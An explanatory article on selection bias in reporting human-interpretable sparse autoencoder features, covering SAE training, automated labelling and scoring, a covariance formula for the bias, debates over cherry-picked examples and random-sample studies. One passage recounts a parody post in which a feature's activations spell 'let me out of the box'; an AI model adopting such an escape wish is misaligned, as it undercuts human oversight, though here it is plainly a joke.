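# Selection bias in choosing human-interpretable features from sparse decompositions of model activations

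## Sparse autoencoders and how their features are given meanings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by finding its working parts. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of candidate parts, called features. Researchers describe and publish mainly the features whose meaning they can put into words. Selection bias arises when they treat these features as representative of all the features. If the features they can name differ from the rest, for instance in how much the model depends on them, conclusions drawn from them may hold only for the part of the model that people can easily describe.

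### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small open models. In the smaller, Pythia-70M, an activation in the residual stream (the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to) has 512 numbers.

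In a model's MLP layers, each number is the output of one simple unit, called a neuron. A neuron that became active only on French text would be easy to label, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A much-cited neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When one of the team rated the interpretability of that model's neurons, without knowing which items were neurons, the median score was 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a guess.

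The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are rare. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data. On this view, the right unit of analysis is the direction rather than the neuron. A model's true features are the variables it uses in its computation, if such variables exist.

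A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens everywhere else, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training pushes the neuron towards responding to two unrelated contexts.

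Late in 2026, several researchers revisited the argument that individual neurons can be interpreted. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. They found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a single concept, which can determine whether a neuron has one meaning, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Such choices may have a large effect. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With different tools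 and a different standard, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same network, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The same article reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is unconvinced, because even when researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Few current tools work on neurons anyway, and many use learned dictionaries instead.

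### What an SAE computes

An SAE is a small separate network. Researchers train it on a large stock of recorded activations while the language model itself stays frozen, as in the setup that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lays out. The first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a sparse code z:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each feature, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code has one entry per feature, and most entries are zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

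x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b

Each d_j is a direction in the activation space, and z_j is the strength with which feature j is active on this token. The full set of directions is the dictionary. A feature is one unit of it: the direction together with the record of when and how strongly the unit is active. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

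L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty has to take their length into account. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every z_j and stretch every d_j to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of the code.

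Dictionaries usually have many more features than the space they describe has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each of their three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

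Three directions in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. They are 120 degrees apart and each has length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Both offsets are zero. Suppose the activation is x = (−1, 1.73), which is twice d₂. The codes (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) all rebuild it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. Their squared error is therefore the same, but their penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 17λ, so the code with a single active feature has the lowest loss. An encoder finds that code in one step if the rows of W are the directions themselves. Multiplying W by x gives (−1, 2, −1), and ReLU changes this to (0, 2, 0).

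Superposition works only when few features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no decoder could recover them.

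*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky and Chlenski, uses transcoders to trace how a model's parts work together. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, while an SAE learns to reconstruct the activation it was given.

### What training rewards

Neither term of the loss depends on whether people can interpret the features. In the toy dictionary, suppose that features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together at equal strength. Using two separate directions then adds 2λ to the loss each time, while a single direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) gives the same reconstruction and adds only λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, whether or not anyone has a word for the combination.

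Researchers hope that sparsity leads to the true features anyway. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental results showing that a sparsity penalty can recover the directions that generated a set of data. But *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that even if superposition is true and the model is built out of atomic variables, many of those variables could match no concept that people find interpretable. A perfect dictionary would then contain features that nobody could name.

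Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tend to contain interpretable features, though they call the loss "only a proxy" for what they care about. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They therefore used several signals, and the first on their list was manual inspection of whether the features seemed interpretable. Human judgement can thus already affect which dictionary researchers keep, even though it is not part of the loss.

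### How a feature gets its name

The features of a trained SAE have no labels. To label a feature, researchers collect texts on which it is active, often the texts that activate it most. They read these texts or have a language model describe what they share, then test the description on other texts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that does this without a human reader. They record every feature's activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they take 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens, and ask a second language model, the explainer, for a short description. At the prices they paid, describing a million features costs about 200 dollars.

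One feature in their illustration is active in "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer's description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with the sense of a return or reversal. That is a fair guess, but the examples leave a lot of room for other descriptions.

A feature's description depends heavily on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on only the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but fail to fit the feature's weaker activity. Descriptions based on examples drawn evenly from all levels of strength can become too broad to mean much. An Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary shows how much strong and weak activity can differ. Above an activation of 5, 98% of the tokens that activate the feature are Arabic script,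 but only 25% are when it is barely active. Someone who read only the top passages would call it a pure Arabic-script feature, though much of its weaker activity is on other text.

Some features give the explainer few examples or none. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%. Paulo and colleagues also expect passages of 32 tokens to miss features that respond to something spread over a longer stretch. Other features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One in the same model makes it produce words related to reputation, but no simple property of the preceding text explains when the feature is active.

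### Scoring the description

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model predicts where a feature is active from the feature's description alone. Researchers commonly set up this test in one of three ways.

Simulation is the oldest of these scoring methods. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for neurons. The scoring model reads a passage and predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Suppose that on the five words "they were forced to retreat" the true values are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8. A model given the description "going back" might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.97. If it puts the 10 on "forced" instead, the correlation is −0.32, even though it correctly predicted that the feature would activate somewhere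 in the phrase. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages that mix the feature's strongest examples with random text. This favours descriptions that fit the feature's strongest activations.

Detection is a less demanding test, in which the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. Given the description about returning, it should accept "want to quickly circle back" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". It doesn't have to identify the word responsible, so a description that captures the right kind of context can score well even if it is vague about the token. Each answer is short, so the test can include passages from the whole range of activation strengths. It also includes passages where the feature is inactive, which penalises descriptions that are too broad.

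Fuzzing tests a description at the level of single tokens. The scoring model is given passages with certain words marked and must classify whether the marks are in the right place. For example, in "were forced to retreat", a mark on "retreat" is correct and a mark on "were" is not. Among the tests that need less compute than simulation, fuzzing agrees best with it. Its weakness, the reverse of detection's, is that a description can score well without capturing the context. A feature might be active on "the" only in mathematical prose, yet the description "the word *the*" would do well at fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both fuzzing and detection.

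All three tests measure only how well a description fits a pattern of activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights. A feature counts as interpretable if a short description predicts when it is active, and researchers decide how accurate the prediction must be. Cunningham and colleagues list results for the first five features of one dictionary, in the arbitrary order produced by training. Among these, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55, a description of legal terms and court references scores 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, which is worse than no prediction at all.

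Few readers see features in that order. Bricken and colleagues say that the features they examine most closely, including the Arabic-script feature and one for DNA sequences, were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues open with features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these four for their straightforward meanings and warn that the four are not meant to represent the dictionaries as a whole.

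## How choosing meaningful-looking features distorts the picture

Researchers warned about hand-picked examples in interpretability research before the current interest in SAEs. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised studies that explained a whole network by describing a few of its neurons. Researchers who do this assume that the chosen neurons are representative of the rest, often without checking. A short formula gives the size of the error when the assumption is false.

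### The size of the error

Let T be any property that has a number for every feature in a dictionary. It could be the rise in the model's loss when a researcher ablates the feature, a rating of how abstract the feature is, or its similarity to the closest feature in another model. Let s be the chance that researchers report the feature, for instance by describing it in a paper. E[·] stands for the average over the whole dictionary. An average over the reported features weights each feature by its s, and the rest follows from the definition of covariance:

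E[T | reported] = E[Ts] / E[s]

Cov(T, s) = E[Ts] − E[T] E[s]

E[T | reported] − E[T] = Cov(T, s) / E[s]

The last line is the selection bias in T. The average over a short list of features will also differ from the true average by chance, but that error shrinks as the list grows. The selection bias is zero exactly when T and s are uncorrelated across the dictionary. Random sampling guarantees this for every property, because s is then the same for all features. Without random sampling, a particular T may still be uncorrelated with s, but this only makes the average unbiased. If researchers skip the features at both extremes of T, they can get the average right and still underestimate how much T varies across features.

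In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features, 40% are interpretable. Each interpretable feature has a 5% chance of being reported, and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. On average, researchers would report 200 interpretable features and 30 others, so about 87% of the reported features would be interpretable, compared with 40% of the dictionary.

| | Features in the dictionary | Chance of a report | Expected number of reports |
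|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Not interpretable | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.3% | 230 |

Of the 230 reported features, 200 (87%) are interpretable, compared with 40% of all features. The formula gives the same difference. If T is 1 for an interpretable feature and 0 for any other, the covariance is 0.0108 and the average of s is 0.023, so the bias is 0.0108 / 0.023, or 0.47. Reporting more features at the same relative rates would not reduce the bias. If the chance of being reported were 50% for interpretable features and 5% for the others, researchers would report 2,300 features, and 87% of them would still be interpretable.

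The effect on other properties depends on how interpretable features differ from the rest. Suppose that ablating an interpretable feature raises the model's loss by 3 units on average, that ablating any other feature raises it by 2, and that researchers ignore importance when they choose within each group. The average over the dictionary is 2.4, but the average over the reported features is 2.87, so features look more important than they are. If the two figures are swapped, the true average is 2.6 and the reported one is 2.13, so features look less important than they are. If both groups have the same average, the reported average is correct, even though 87% of the reported features are interpretable. To find out which case holds, researchers need to compare the interpretable features with those left off the list.

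Even a weak correlation between T and s causes a large bias when the selection is severe. Measured in standard deviations of T, the bias equals the correlation between T and s multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of s to the average of s. In the example, that ratio is about 1, so a correlation of 0.05 would shift the average of T by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. If researchers deliberately pick 20 features out of 10,000 and ignore the rest, the ratio is about 22, and the same correlation shifts the average of T by more than a full standard deviation.

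Researchers can undo the bias by reweighting if they know the chance that each kind of feature gets reported. In the example, counting each reported interpretable feature 20 times and each reported uninterpretable feature 200 times recovers the original 4,000 and 6,000. In practice, these chances are rarely known, and reweighting can't work if researchers never report uninterpretable features.

### Where selection enters

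A feature appears in a paper only if it survives several decisions. Its overall chance of selection, s, is the product of its chances at each stage, so mild preferences compound. If interpretable features are twice as likely as others to survive each of three stages, they are eight times as likely to survive all three. A dictionary in which 40% of features are interpretable would then produce a report in which 84% are.

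Selection starts before the final dictionary exists. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated 2026 song about interpretability methods, points out that SAE training is only officially unsupervised. Researchers who don't get the features they expect adjust the set-up and train again, which amounts to informal supervision. For example, Bricken and colleagues repeatedly reset units that had stopped responding during training, and found that this reduced the loss and increased the number of features that were likely to be interpretable.

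Choices like these can bias a claim about the model, though not a claim about one finished dictionary. For a claim about the model, the population is the model's true features, if it has any, and s includes the chance that the SAE learns each one. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this chance is lower for features that fire rarely, since the SAE has fewer examples to learn from. They kept finding rarer features as they trained larger dictionaries, which suggests that even the largest dictionaries were incomplete. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the model may have a variable that researchers missed because they chose the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset.

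Researchers may then discard part of the dictionary before analysing it. Of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million, or 11% of the dictionary in total. Their informal impression was that almost none of the features in such ultra-rare groups are interpretable, while almost all of the more frequent ones are. Leaving out the 292 therefore slightly raises the share of features that are interpretable. If 80% of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the 292 were, putting the 292 back would lower the share to 74%.

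Whether to discard the ultra-rare features depends on what they are. Bricken and colleagues regard them as a by-product of SAE training. They found that longer training left more of these features completely inactive, as expected if they were already nearly dead. A replication by Neel Nanda, which appears alongside their paper, provides evidence against this view. In Nanda's SAE, trained on a different one-layer model, more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, which suggested to Nanda that it was something real in the model, though its meaning remained unclear. Discarding the rare features would remove most of that dictionary and possibly a direction that the model uses.

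No one can read every feature in a large dictionary, so researchers often search for features that match a concept they already have in mind. For their detailed case studies, Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), because a simple program can recognise each of them. They note that text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to define. They mainly studied the feature that was most active on each kind of text, which leaves out other features that respond to the same text. In a random sample of text, their main Arabic feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. A search by concept also cannot find features for which the searcher has no concept. Some of its matches will be coincidences, which researchers can correct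 for statistically, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does.

Researchers then decide which examples to publish. Leavitt and Morcos note that people who inspect examples by eye can cherry-pick without meaning to. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, raises the same concern about mechanistic interpretability, because many of the field's current findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgement.

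Researchers also select features when they connect them into a diagram of a computation. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of a model with a transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret, and traces the computation through them on a given prompt. To make the resulting graph readable, a researcher usually has to group related features by hand into "supernodes". A feature with no clear meaning doesn't fit into any group. If the researcher leaves it out, every step in the finished diagram has a name, whether or not the model's computation can be described that way.

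*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to group features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that take two steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the pipeline found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. Automating the grouping saves a lot of work, but it doesn't remove the selection. The language model sees only the descriptions, so a feature with a poor description is still hard to place, and the test was for a step that the researchers already expected. The choice of prompts also matters, because Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from such graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they highlighted were successes.

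*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a feedback loop in which the choice of data biases the dictionary, and people read too much into the feature labels and accept strong claims after weak validation. Those claims affect which data researchers choose next.

### Errors that look similar

A wrong label is an error about one feature. Reporting the entire dictionary would eliminate selection bias but would not correct the label. Selection bias can also occur when every label is right, since all 200 interpretable features in the invented example could have perfect descriptions.

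Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the passages that activate a feature may all fit a single concept without showing how reliably the feature activates on similar passages. A feature labelled "Arabic script" could be inactive on most Arabic text, and someone who read only its activating examples would not learn this. To measure this reliability, Tian and colleagues have a language model write new text that resembles the examples, then check whether the feature is active on it.

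People can also see a meaning that isn't there. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, an April Fools' post, parodies this. One feature looks meaningless until the authors round its activations to four levels and read them as Morse code, which spells "let me out of the box". Another is labelled as active on events that *The Simpsons* predicted. The authors keep this label even though one of the feature's top examples is first contact with aliens in 2025, which the show had not predicted and which had not happened.

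The post's joking advice to adjust the display until an uninterpretable feature starts to make sense is close to real practice. Bricken and colleagues write that some features made no sense to them at first but became clear on closer inspection. They may well have been right, but a closer look can also lead people to see a pattern that isn't there. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspection by eye can work like a Rorschach test, in which people find their own expectations in an inkblot. Researchers can check whether the pattern is real by using the label to predict the feature's activity on new text. Without that check, a wrong label can also add to selection bias, because it moves a meaningless feature into the group that researchers report.

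Polysemanticity, by contrast, is a property of a neuron or feature. Researchers could report polysemantic features in the right proportion and still fail to recognise them as polysemantic if they read only the strongest examples of each one. The formula also covers this case, with tokens in place of features. Let T be 1 if a token fits the label, and let s be the chance that the reader sees it. Arabic script makes up 81% of all the tokens that activate Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic feature but 98% of the strongest examples, so someone who reads only those examples will overestimate the fit by 17 percentage points.

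Printing a chosen example is also acceptable if the claim is modest enough. Bricken and colleagues offer their cherry-picked features as an existence proof, and one good example is enough to show that such features occur. They used blinded ratings of a random sample to assess how interpretable the other features are. Using the showcase features for that assessment would introduce selection bias.

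Leavitt and Morcos advise that when researchers use an example to build intuition, they show where it lies in the distribution. In a caption, they might give the feature's rank by interpretability score among all 4,096, or report that they looked at 60 others before choosing it. Readers can also draw their own sample if the whole dictionary is public. Bricken and colleagues' online browser, for example, can list the features in random order.

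### Whether a hand-picked example is evidence

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability relied too much on hand-picked examples. His targets included earlier work by Chris Olah and others, which used computer-generated images to illustrate what neurons in vision models respond to. The published images were easy to describe, but Casper found random images of the same kind, from a deep layer of a similar network, much less clear.

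The same line of work explained circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons. A large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and Casper objected that the researchers had picked out a few that made sense without correcting for all the others they could have picked. Casper considers such a circuit a good hypothesis that still needs testing. Casper accepts the use of examples to help readers build intuition, and admits to opening papers with the rosiest ones, but objects to papers that build their whole argument on chosen examples. Casper argues that a field that accepts this as normal will tend to develop methods that work well in the best case, while safety requires methods that work well in the average or worst case.

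In 2024 Casper made a similar charge against Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had shown that changing the strength of selected features changes the model's behaviour. Casper would have preferred them to start from a fixed list of changes, try to make each one with SAE features, and compare the results with those of other methods. A fixed list removes the correlation between s and success, provided that researchers report every item, including the failures. Casper took a similar precaution when criticising how interpretability researchers evaluate their methods, reviewing every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title rather than choosing convenient targets. There were only four, and Casper judged that none tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling.

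In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend looking at examples. They argue that interpretability is too young a field for researchers to know what to measure, and that a precise number can still be wrong. In one of their own projects, a change to SAE training looked promising on summary statistics, and they realised that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

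To decide whether an observation is real, they look for a "signal of structure", a pattern that cannot be an artefact of the measurement or come from some other source, and so must reflect something in the object itself. One of their examples is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells seen through a microscope. They say it would be just as convincing if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never mentioned them.

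The complexity of a pattern is a good answer to the worry that it arose by chance. Among 10,000 features, a pattern that chance produces in one feature out of 1,000 will appear about ten times, but one that chance produces in one out of a trillion will almost certainly not appear. Olah and Jermyn don't calculate such odds, but rely on patterns so complex that the calculation seems unnecessary. This works for Hooke's cells but is less convincing for a feature whose top passages merely share a theme. Leavitt and Morcos recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. That is compatible with trusting complex patterns, because a result can feel intuitive without being complex.

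Finding intricate structure in a feature does not address the other worry, that the chosen examples are unrepresentative. Hooke's drawing showed that cork has cells, but not how many other materials do. Similarly, an intricate feature shows that the dictionary contains at least one such feature, but not whether the rest are like it.

Olah and Jermyn also make an exception for patterns that may come from the data. Their example is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A saliency map can look intricate simply because the photograph is. Leavitt and Morcos describe a test of this in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the experimenters reset all of the network's parameters. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network.

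SAE features fall under the same exception. DNA sequences and Arabic script are highly regular before any model processes them, so a feature that is active only on DNA might reflect the text more than the model. Olah and Jermyn say that such cases need a separate argument or experiment, and Bricken and colleagues supply one by looking at how their features affect the model's output. They trained their SAE only on one layer's activations, without any information about how the rest of the model uses them, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the output, that effect must come from the model. In the examples they show, setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses that feature, but they chose it because it was easy to analyse, so it may not be typical.

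*Methodological disaster zone* is sympathetic to Olah and Jermyn's case for free exploration but wary of where it can lead. Its author began in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still only a "program" after more than 30 years of intense study. The author argues that without shared tests, popular groups get attention whatever they do and outsiders with new ideas struggle to be heard, so a field can end up selecting its ideas as unevenly as its examples. The author helped build AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs at steering a model's behaviour. Building AxBench took a few months and very little money, and the author suggests that Anthropic could afford to make a new version every week and still explore as before.

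## How interpretable the typical feature is

Studying only the interpretable features in a dictionary introduces less bias when they make up more of it, for a given gap between them and the other features. If their share is p, their average for any property differs from the whole dictionary's average by (1 − p) times that gap. For example, suppose ablating an interpretable feature raises the loss by 3 units on average, and ablating any other feature raises it by 2. Studying only the interpretable features then overestimates the average increase by 0.6 units when p is 40%, but by only 0.1 when p is 90%.

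To estimate p, researchers need a fair sample of features and, for each feature, a fair sample of the tokens that activate it. If they draw features at random but read only the examples that activate each one most strongly, their estimate can still be badly wrong.

### Rating features drawn at random

Bricken and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind on their one-layer model. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features. To avoid judging units by their top examples alone, the team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width, and Jermyn scored intervals separately against one hypothesis about the unit's meaning. The rubric has a maximum of 14 points and covers the rater's confidence in the explanation, how well the activations and the effect on the output fit it, and how specific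 it is.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals, about 2.5 per unit. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team's admittedly subjective impression was that features scoring above 8 were quite interpretable, and more than half of the feature intervals scored above that.

The result doesn't depend much on the 460 dead or ultra-rare features that the team set aside. If all of them had scored 0, the median for the whole dictionary would be roughly the score at the 44th percentile of the sample. The bigger weakness is that the only rater had helped to write the paper. Blinding protects the comparison between features and neurons, because a lenient rater would be lenient to both. It protects the absolute score less, since another rater might have given the same features an 8. The median also doesn't show how low the scores below it are.

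Two automated tests, which covered more features, also scored features above neurons. In one, Anthropic's Claude predicted activations from a description, making 540 predictions for each feature, and did significantly better for features than for neurons. In the other, Claude used the description to judge whether a feature makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a clear advantage for features, but the descriptions still fall far short of fully explaining what a typical feature does to the output.

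Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how far the showcase results of Templeton and colleagues generalise. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with 32 public SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features that a language model had already labelled. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", matched its label as well as any published example. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences that ranged in topic from quantum physics to cappuccino. Features for regret and mourning, for "would have" and similar phrases, and for making lists also matched their labels.

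Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" also responds to "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a picture. Ronge and colleagues also found features that are active on more than 90% of all tokens, including one labelled as discussions of climate change that is active on nearly 97%.

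Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Five features in the same layer had labels that mention coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The researchers wrote a list of ten words or phrases to match each label and recorded how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. The drinks feature depends on the preceding words. It is active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

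Ronge and colleagues conclude that published work tends to show the most successful features and leaves the proportion of less interpretable ones unclear. They cannot supply that proportion either, because the 32 dictionaries together have about a million features and the researchers say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They defend their use of examples by arguing that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern if people want to rely on a method where safety is critical. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but a hand-picked failure, like a hand-picked success, is weak evidence of how many such features there are.

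### Top examples from one dataset

The warning about top examples is older than SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

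On the Quora questions, neuron 221's top sentences asked about the meaning of particular songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. If researchers had each studied a different one of these datasets, they would all have found a clear pattern and labeled the neuron confidently, but their labels would have differed.

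Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, the top sentences for one of 33 random directions in the activation space, or, in 29 cases, random sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four sources of sentences, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

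In another 38% of the random sets, only one of the two annotators saw a pattern. On average, each annotator therefore found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. This matters for any study with one rater, although Jermyn's rubric required much more than a shared theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to annotator errors but mainly to two properties of the data and the model. The four sources occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from source to source. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the few sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a theme. This explains why a random direction, which there is no reason to expect the model to use, looks as meaningful as a neuron.

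Some patterns do hold along a whole direction, but often only within one dataset. For 27% of the word-neuron pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. The pattern held in both the novels and the first Wikipedia set for only 7.4% of pairs.

They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Taking the top ten activations from the pooled datasets would not be enough, because in 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, the top ten activations in one were all higher than those in the other. The pooled top ten would then have come entirely from one dataset.

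The exact rates may not carry over to SAEs, because BERT's neurons are not sparse features and each activation in the experiment summarised a whole sentence. But most SAE labels also come from examples in a single body of text, so the same problem can arise if that text lacks some of the contexts in which a feature is active.

### Which activations to count

Sampling from a feature's whole activation range avoids the problem with top examples, but researchers must still decide how much weight to give each part. Most features are weakly active far more often than strongly active. Sampling from eleven intervals of equal width, as Bricken and colleagues did, therefore gives the rare strong activations much more weight than a random sample of active tokens would.

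A hypothetical bridge feature shows how large the effect can be. It is active on 1,000 tokens: 800 at strength 1, 150 at strength 5 and 50 at strength 9. The tokens are about bridges in 5% of cases at strength 1, half of cases at strength 5 and all cases at strength 9.

| How the tokens are weighted | Share that fits the label "bridges" |
|---|---|
| Strongest tokens only | 100% |
| Each of the three levels equally | 52% |
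| Each token by its activation | 43% |
| Each active token equally | 17% |

All four figures correctly describe the same feature. A reader who sees only "52%" or "17%" cannot tell whether two studies found different features or weighted similar ones differently.

Bricken and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their own ratings, where the explanations fitted the higher activation intervals better than the lower ones. They suggest that some learned directions may be at a slight angle to the directions they want to find. A strong activation would then usually mean that the intended concept is present, while a weak one could come from something else that points partly the same way.

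The best-known feature, which Templeton and colleagues used to make Claude talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge, has the same problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted soon afterwards, argues that the name fits the feature only when it is very strongly active, which is less than 10% of the time. That figure is a rough estimate, read by eye from a published graph. In Templeton and colleagues' own automated ratings, the median passage where the feature is active was irrelevant to the bridge. By contrast, 81% of all active tokens fit the label for Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic feature, so the fit varies widely even among hand-picked features.

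The post also objects to drawing examples from evenly spaced intervals, because this makes a feature look more consistent than it usually is. It suggests printing, next to each group of examples, the group's share of all activations. A reader would then know if a convincing set of passages covered only, say, 0.4% of the feature's activity.

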